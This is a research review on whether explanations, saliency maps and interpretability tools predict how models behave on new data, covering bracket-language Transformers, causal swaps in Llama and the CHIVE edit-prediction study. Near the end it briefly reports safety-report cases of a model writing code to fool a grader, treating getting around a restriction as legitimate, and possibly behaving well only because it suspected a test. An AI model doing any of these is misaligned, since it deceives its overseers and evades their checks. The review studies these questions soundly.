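A developer often has several trained models and wants to know which will do best on new data. Ying and colleagues tested whether explanations help predict this. They measured accuracy and several kinds of right reasons on familiar data for 100 of their models, then used these measurements to predict out-of-distribution accuracy.

In-distribution accuracy alone correlated with OOD accuracy at 0.86. The best single measure of right reasons, accuracy when the model sees only the marked regions, correlated at 0.33. Prediction did not improve when in-distribution accuracy was combined with all the measures of right reasons (0.85) or with the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations (0.86). Adding the models' average confidence raised the correlation to 0.91, though it did not help with a second type of model. The shift in this study changed the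 mix of questions, and explanations of image regions might be more useful when the images change.

Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, found a case in which explanations do help. They assumed that a developer has ten labelled examples from a new setting and wants to rank models by how well they will perform there. The obvious method is to compare the models' accuracy on those examples. The alternative is to use each model's attributions on the same examples to score how closely it follows a known shortcut.

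In one task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Many models predict that it does whenever the second sentence appears word for word within the first. This fails for "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor", which contains "The manager knew the athlete" but doesn't imply it. The corresponding score compares the attributions of the words that the two sentences share. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly, where chance is 50%. The models had the same architecture but were trained on different amounts of data from the new setting.

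| | Paraphrases with swapped words | Repeated word sequence | Repeated clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Attribution score designed for the shortcut | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Best general attribution score | 74.3% | 69.2% | 75.2% |

The designed scores beat accuracy by one to six points. They are most useful for comparing models that perform almost equally well. In another test, accuracy on ten examples correctly ranked a model with 98% OOD accuracy above one with 95% only 58% of the time, while the attribution score did so every time. But a developer has to know the shortcut to design such a score, and the general scores did much worse than counting correct answers.

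Singhal and colleagues also compared models with different architectures, and here the scores could be consistently wrong. In the paraphrase task, the score for shared words nearly always ranked two versions of the language model RoBERTa above two other models, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. This ranking was right for the RoBERTa version with 82.9% OOD accuracy but wrong for the one with 69.7%, so the score reflected architecture rather than OOD accuracy. Accuracy on ten examples also did poorly in these comparisons, at 61% overall.

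The attribution scores don't use the labels, so a hospital with unlabelled X-rays could calculate something similar if it knew which shortcut to look for, even though it couldn't measure accuracy. If it can get ten X-rays labelled, though, it should start by counting the model's mistakes on them.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan propose in *Explanation Alignment* a general measure that does not require knowing the shortcut. They compare each saliency map with the region a person would consider important, and average the agreement over a whole dataset. Their experiments show that the measure, like the planted-feature tests, can expose a model that relies on an irrelevant cue. The highest-scoring pixel in the saliency map was never in the mouth for a classifier that had learned to detect smiles partly from hair colour, but it was in the mouth in 26% of pictures for a classifier trained on balanced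 data.

Bang and colleagues then applied the measure to 195 ImageNet classifiers. For each one, they fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity, using a single labelled example of each class in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. Agreement with people on ImageNet did not correlate with accuracy on CIFAR-100. They suggest that either the measure does not predict generalisation, or finding the right region is unimportant for small images that usually contain a single object. The test also differs from the usual change of distribution because the classes were new. Agreement scores are not comparable between architectures, since gradient maps look blocky for some of them.

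Another of their experiments suggests that no single measure of plausibility is likely to predict transfer, because which explanation is most reassuring depends on how the new data will differ. They trained three smile detectors in the same way, and each reached 92% or 93% accuracy. The highest-scoring pixel was in the mouth for 84% of pictures with the first detector, 39% with the second and 0.2% with the third, which relied more on the nose. A person would probably find the first detector's explanations the most plausible. Yet if people in the new pictures wore masks over their mouths, that detector might well do worse than one that also used the eyes or cheeks.

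### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled the matter. The most favourable result comes from *From Attribution to Action* (2025), which trains a classifier's saliency maps to match regions that a second component learns to select. When the researchers trained on one VLCS collection and tested on another, accuracy reached 96.6%, compared with 91.9% for the strongest competing method. The method also did best in most other pairings. The paper attributes these gains to features that stay useful across collections, but higher accuracy alone cannot establish that, because Ferreira and colleagues found similar gains in models whose reliance on the approved features had hardly changed.

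Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models on highlighted words in six text datasets. This training improved BERT's classification in a new domain, but the results varied between tasks and models. The sufficiency of the highlighted words did not predict whether training on them helped.

Researchers who train for plausible explanations have also become more careful about what they claim. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports explanations that match human highlights better, but warns that a closer match does not guarantee that they accurately describe what caused the model's decision. To show that plausible explanations improve transfer, an experiment would have to change the human-highlighted features directly and confirm that the trained model relies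 on them more, then compare its OOD accuracy with that of a model trained on random annotations.

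## Whether a model's internal mechanisms predict its behaviour on new data

Researchers who study a model's internals hope to learn the procedure it follows, as well as which parts of an input matter. If they know the procedure it follows on familiar data, they may be able to predict what it will do on new data. This inference depends on premise 4, that the model will use the same features on the new data, or in this case carry out the same steps. Researchers have tested the premise mostly on simple tasks, where a correct procedure is known.

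### Simplified models that stop matching the original

An account of a mechanism leaves out detail, so it is in effect a simpler model that stands in for the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether these simpler models stay accurate on new data. They trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings of nested brackets such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

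A Transformer finds it with attention. Each position i in the string has a list of numbers called a query, q_i, and each position j up to and including i has a key, k_j. The weight that position i gives to position j is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l)}.$$

Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys using common interpretation methods. One method kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most across a sample of training strings. Another sorted them into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. They then put the simplified queries and keys back into the model and compared its predictions with the original's.

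A simplified version of the model with only four directions agreed with the original almost every time when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original model generalises.

Another simplification, which put all the attention on the single position with the highest weight, led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original model closely on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate.

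The simplified queries and keys still showed coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which may be enough to find the right partner in familiar strings. The errors suggest that they had lost finer detail. At depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, the original model mostly succeeded, while a version simplified to eight directions did poorly.

Larger models trained to predict the next character in Java programs gave similar results. Their simplified versions agreed with them more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying a single attention head, one of several parallel attention units in each layer, reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. More deeply nested Java code produced no visible gap, so not every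 shift causes one. Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the directions or clusters with data from the new setting might help in some cases, but a developer cannot do that if the forecast is needed before such data exist.

### Checking whether a known mechanism is still at work

Researchers can check for a mechanism on each new input instead of assuming that it carries over. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their tasks, the model reads a prompt such as "Then, Alice and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a drink to" and has to complete it with the name that occurs only once.

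They begin with a hypothesis from earlier research about the procedure the model uses. In this case, the hypothesis is that the model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copies the name from that position. Under this hypothesis, the position is the internal variable that determines the answer.

Next they look for the part of the model's activity that holds this variable. They run the model on two familiar sentences, a base and a source, and record the activity r at the same place in both. They then replace one component of the base's activity with the source's:

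$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The matrix Q defines the directions to swap, and I is the identity matrix. Everything outside those directions keeps its base value. If the base is the sentence about Alice and Bob, and the unrepeated name in the source came second, a successful swap makes the model answer "Bob" instead of "Alice". Training adjusts Q until swaps produce the answers that the hypothesis implies.

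The last step is the forecast. The researchers take a new sentence, for instance one with the names of Chinese poets, and copy its position value into k familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\big[\text{the answer after swap } i \text{ is the one the hypothesis implies}\big].$$

If the model computed "second" clearly for the new sentence, its answers for the familiar sentences should all switch to the second name in each. If the answers are mixed, the model probably did not follow its usual procedure, and its answer to the new sentence is more likely to be wrong. The method requires correct answers for the familiar sentences but not for the new ones.

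Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, with two shifts each. They compared it with the model's confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from internal activity whether an answer is correct. The table shows one shift per task. The scores are AUCs for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The confidence column gives the best of four versions, and the probe reads the activity at the last word of the prompt.

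| Task | Internal variable | Shift | Confidence | Probe | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the unrepeated name | Its position | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Whether it passes each limit | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name the country a city is in | The country | Worked examples only from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
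| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the answer | Extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refuse to discuss Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Swapping gave the best forecasts for eight of the ten shifts and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. It did better because its scores fell less when the data shifted. On the price task with the usual dollar sign, the probe scored 0.955 and swapping 0.907. With a different currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.627 and swapping to 0.856. On the city task, confidence and swapping scored about the same when the worked examples came from Vietnam (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, which reduced the model's accuracy much more, confidence fell to 0.739 and swapping stayed at 0.931.

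These results support a narrower claim than premise 4. They show that researchers can often tell when the mechanism has failed to carry over to new data, provided they can run the model on the new input. They do not show that the mechanism will carry over, and the forecasts are useful because it sometimes doesn't. The shifts also left the correct procedure unchanged, and the new data differed from the prompts used to find the variable but not necessarily from Llama's training data, which nobody outside Meta can inspect.

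The method depends on a good hypothesis about the model's procedure. For the exam questions, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, not how it solves problems in law or algebra, and the method had no clear advantage over using the model's confidence. A radiologist's procedure is at least as hard to write down as a lawyer's, so the method may have the same limitation in radiology.

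### Models that agree on familiar data and follow different rules

A harder test is to predict behaviour on new data from a model's internals on familiar data alone. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j characters of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

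$$\text{Equal count: } o(n)=c(n)$$
$$\text{Nested: } o(n)=c(n)\ \text{ and }\ o(j)\ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j$$

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. "(())" is true under both, and "(()(" is false under both, so a model could be perfectly accurate with either. The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested. The string "())(()" is an example:

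| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total at the end is zero, so a model that only counts brackets answers "true". But position 3 has a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket to match, so a model that follows the nesting rule answers "false".

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. On the new strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time, and most of the rest fell in between. The models differed in number of layers and attention heads, how strongly training penalised large weights (weight decay), and random seed. Even models with the same settings could end up with very different rules. This is an example of underspecification in which the competing rules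 are known exactly.

Eighteen of the models are a counterexample to premise 4. On the new strings, they output "true" whenever the first character was an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it is right for every true string but only half of the false ones, which would have made them 75% accurate instead of 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. A perfectly faithful account of how these models handled familiar strings could have left out the rule.

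The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention. They examined how much weight each head gave to each character just before the model answered. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, such as position 3 above, from all the others. They found two main types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** give most weight to the positions that break the nesting rule.
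- **Sign-matching heads** do so only if the last position also breaks it, and otherwise favour the positions that don't.

In "())(()", a violation-detecting head would favour position 3, and a sign-matching head would favour the other five.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings gave the nesting rule's answer on new strings more than half the time. But 32% of the models that mostly gave that answer had no such head, so the head was not necessary. The table gives each predictor's AUC for identifying nesting models among models not used to fit it. The attention statistics are simple summaries, such as the largest weight, that don't take nesting into account.

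| Predictor | Models chosen at random | Models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks nesting on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models chosen at random, the training settings were more useful for predicting a model's behaviour on new data than its internal mechanisms were. The internal mechanisms became valuable when the combination of layers and weight decay was new, because the settings alone then predicted little better than chance.

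A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The grammatical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?". Another rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". The training sentences fitted both rules. A head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow the grammatical rule, with an AUC of 0.76. This evidence is weaker than for brackets, because 76% of the models with such a head mostly followed the grammatical rule, and the reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models did.

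### Removing the patterns

If the attention patterns carry out the nesting rule, removing them should make models follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this on the bracket models by forcing every head to give all earlier characters equal weight. On new strings, models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. The sign-matching pattern was correlated with following the rule across models, but within each model it reduced how often the model followed the rule. In the question task, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

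For the bracket models, removing a component reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. A component that seems unnecessary on familiar data could therefore matter a lot on new data. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

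The reversal for sign-matching heads applies only to heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers grouped models by the heads they had on familiar strings, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A forecast can use only heads classified on familiar strings, and for those heads the results of prediction and intervention mostly agree.

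### How the two studies fit together

Huang and colleagues conclude that the internal features that cause a model's answers are the best guide to its behaviour on new data, while Li and colleagues conclude that a feature can be a good guide without causing the behaviour. Both can be right, because they predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers were correct. A feature that only accompanies correct answers on familiar prompts may stop doing so when the prompts change, as the probe on the price task did. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each had learned, and a side effect of learning the rule is enough for that. They compare this to genetics, where red hair can be associated with a different response to painkillers without causing it.

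Their interventions also differed. A swap changes the value of one variable and leaves the rest of the model's activity alone, whereas equalising attention destroys any information in the attention weights. A model with backup components might pass one test and fail the other.

The studies agree that an effect on familiar data is not enough to predict a model's behaviour on new data. Huang and colleagues found parts of the model's early layers where swapping values reliably changed the answer, but these parts were poor predictors of whether an answer on new data would be correct. The model probably computes those values whether or not it answers correctly.

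A hospital could not easily use either method. The swapping method would require X-rays from the new scanner and a tested hypothesis about how the classifier recognises pneumonia. The attention patterns were informative because the researchers had hundreds of similar models and knew how each one behaved on the new strings. A hospital with one classifier and no data from the new site has no such set of models to show which patterns predict good performance.

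### Circuit stability

Another approach is to ask whether a model uses the same components for every version of a task. If it adds short and long numbers with the same components, it has more likely learned a general procedure that will also work for longer ones. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls this property circuit stability. For each connection e between two components, the method measures how much performance changes when that connection is disabled:

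$$c(e)=\mathbb E\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big]$$

M is the model, M with the subscript {e} is the model without the connection, L is a measure of performance, and x and y are a problem and its answer. The connections can then be ranked by importance for each version of the task. Stability is the average correlation between these rankings.

Sun applied this to a small Google model, gemma-2-2b, on addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Order doesn't affect a sum, so a model that had mastered addition should treat "long plus short" and "short plus long" alike. But the ranking of the model's connections differed between the two, and so did its accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%.

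A second test used true-or-false expressions and Microsoft's phi-1.5. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses never changes the answer. The model still used significantly different components on expressions with parentheses, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, since "not (True and False)" is true while "not True and False" is false. The model again used different components with and without parentheses, but its accuracy hardly changed.

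Sun therefore does not treat stability as good in itself. A change of components is a warning only if the correct procedure should stay the same, and somebody has to know in advance whether it should. The case studies measured stability and accuracy on the same versions of each task, so they show that the two are related, but not that stability could have predicted accuracy on an untested version. In a third test, asking two larger models to reason step by step raised both their stability and their accuracy on questions about sport. The versions in that test were random parts of one dataset, so stability mainly measured how much the rankings varied from sample to sample.

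### Prediction as a standard for explanations

Li and colleagues propose judging explanations of a model by whether they predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. They compare this to engineering, where a well-understood instrument has stated tolerances beyond which it may fail. They defend the proposal with instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations rather than describe hidden reality. On this view, an explanation could be useful even if the components it mentions do not carry out the computation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* also requires claims about a model's internals to be predictive, as well as falsifiable and reproducible.

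The standard suits the argument from explanations to performance on new data because that argument is supposed to provide a forecast. But predicting correctly does not by itself show that an explanation was useful. The training settings of the bracket models predicted their rules with an AUC of 0.95 but explained nothing about how the models work. An explanation should therefore help people predict better than they could without it.

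*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) turns the standard into a competition. Each entry receives a difficult mathematics problem that a model has solved and has to predict, from the model's behaviour and internals, whether the model will still succeed when the problem is systematically changed. For example, a program can change the side lengths of a triangle in a geometry problem and recalculate the answer. The organisers' own baseline methods show that the task is hard. Guessing would score 50%, a probe of internal activity scored 58%, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned scored 69%, with wide margins of error for both methods.

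### Predicting the effect of an edit

The most thorough comparison with a baseline comes from a project that Anthropic supported through its fellowship programme. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what a model would do if its prompt were different. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to produce realistic test cases, and it works in four steps:

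1. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Another model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in various ways, runs the model again, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to describe a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused nearly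 all the errors.

The agents' explanations are often convincing, but Karvonen and colleagues do not assume they are correct and use only the measured effects of the edits. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They exclude claims about edits whose effects fell in between. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the agent had thought each one worth testing.

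A predictor, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the model's internal activity. They tested three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity at a chosen word in free text.
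- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active latents at a chosen word, with a description of each. (Latents can differ from one training run of the autoencoder to the next.)

All three had helped in earlier studies in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. The table gives the AUCs of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
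|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of claims before quality filtering. Varying the number of requests did not improve the predictions, nor did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings.

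### Why the tools did not help

The predictor made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if the need to generate text were stated explicitly. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished programs that generate text from those that don't, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

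In another case the tool made the prediction worse. Gemma had to look up a streaming channel, and although the user hadn't named one, it chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. Since xqc is also a famous streamer, the autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. The predictor treated the default setting as irrelevant and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the setting eliminated the behaviour.

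Cases like these roughly cancelled out. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link outright for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the information the predictor already had from the conversation raised the AUC by just 0.001. The autoencoder also made predictions of no effect more common, which lowered the predictor's accuracy from 73% to 63% on true claims and raised it from 74% to 81% on false ones.

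The contrast with the earlier studies suggests that a tool's success at finding planted quirks is a poor guide to how useful it will be for behaviour that nobody planted. Training a model to have a quirk can leave internal traces that nothing in the prompt explains, such as an active representation of a secret word, and a tool can find the quirk by looking for whatever seems out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so it may not stand out.

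Some people value these tools mainly for suggesting what might cause a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the explanation. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

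### The limits of the CHIVE result

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool for the questions in this test, because anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does by trying it, for about one or two dollars per investigation. People need tools when no such experiment is available, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The questions with known answers stand in for those harder ones, on which the tools may perform differently. The researchers also allowed the tools only to read the model's activity, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore does not apply to interventions such as the swaps used by Huang and colleagues. Nobody knows how high a score is possible without running the edits.

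In a blog post of the same title, Karvonen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's use of such tools in its safety reports. Most of the behaviours in their test were simple, such as coding mistakes. The reports cover more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. The reports also often describe what a model believed, for example that it saw getting around a restriction as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed otherwise, a situation nobody has observed. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on questions with checkable answers.

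The same caution applies even more to forecasts for a new setting, because moving a model to another hospital is a much larger change than editing one prompt. With the edited prompts, the predictor could also study the original response before making its estimate.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own responses and trained each model, on about 40,000 examples with known outcomes, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. On new investigations, including some based on a different source of conversations, both models predicted far better than before training. Their AUCs came within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without any such training.

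The skill also carried over to prompts with planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Each model was asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, so it was right about half the time. After training, its accuracy, calculated from the reported error rates, was about 87% when the hint was the user's opinion, but only 65% for hints in exam questions. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, and its accuracy was about 56% for user opinions and 72% for exam questions.

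Researchers tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour using knowledge of its internal state that no observer has. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour, and then trained both on examples of Llama's. A model with such knowledge should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but neither did. The models seem to have learned how a particular model tends to behave, which an outsider can learn equally well.

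Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The larger model became better at recognising when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one did not. For other behaviours, the researchers gave the explanations to separate models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations described specific effects with confidence and were often wrong.
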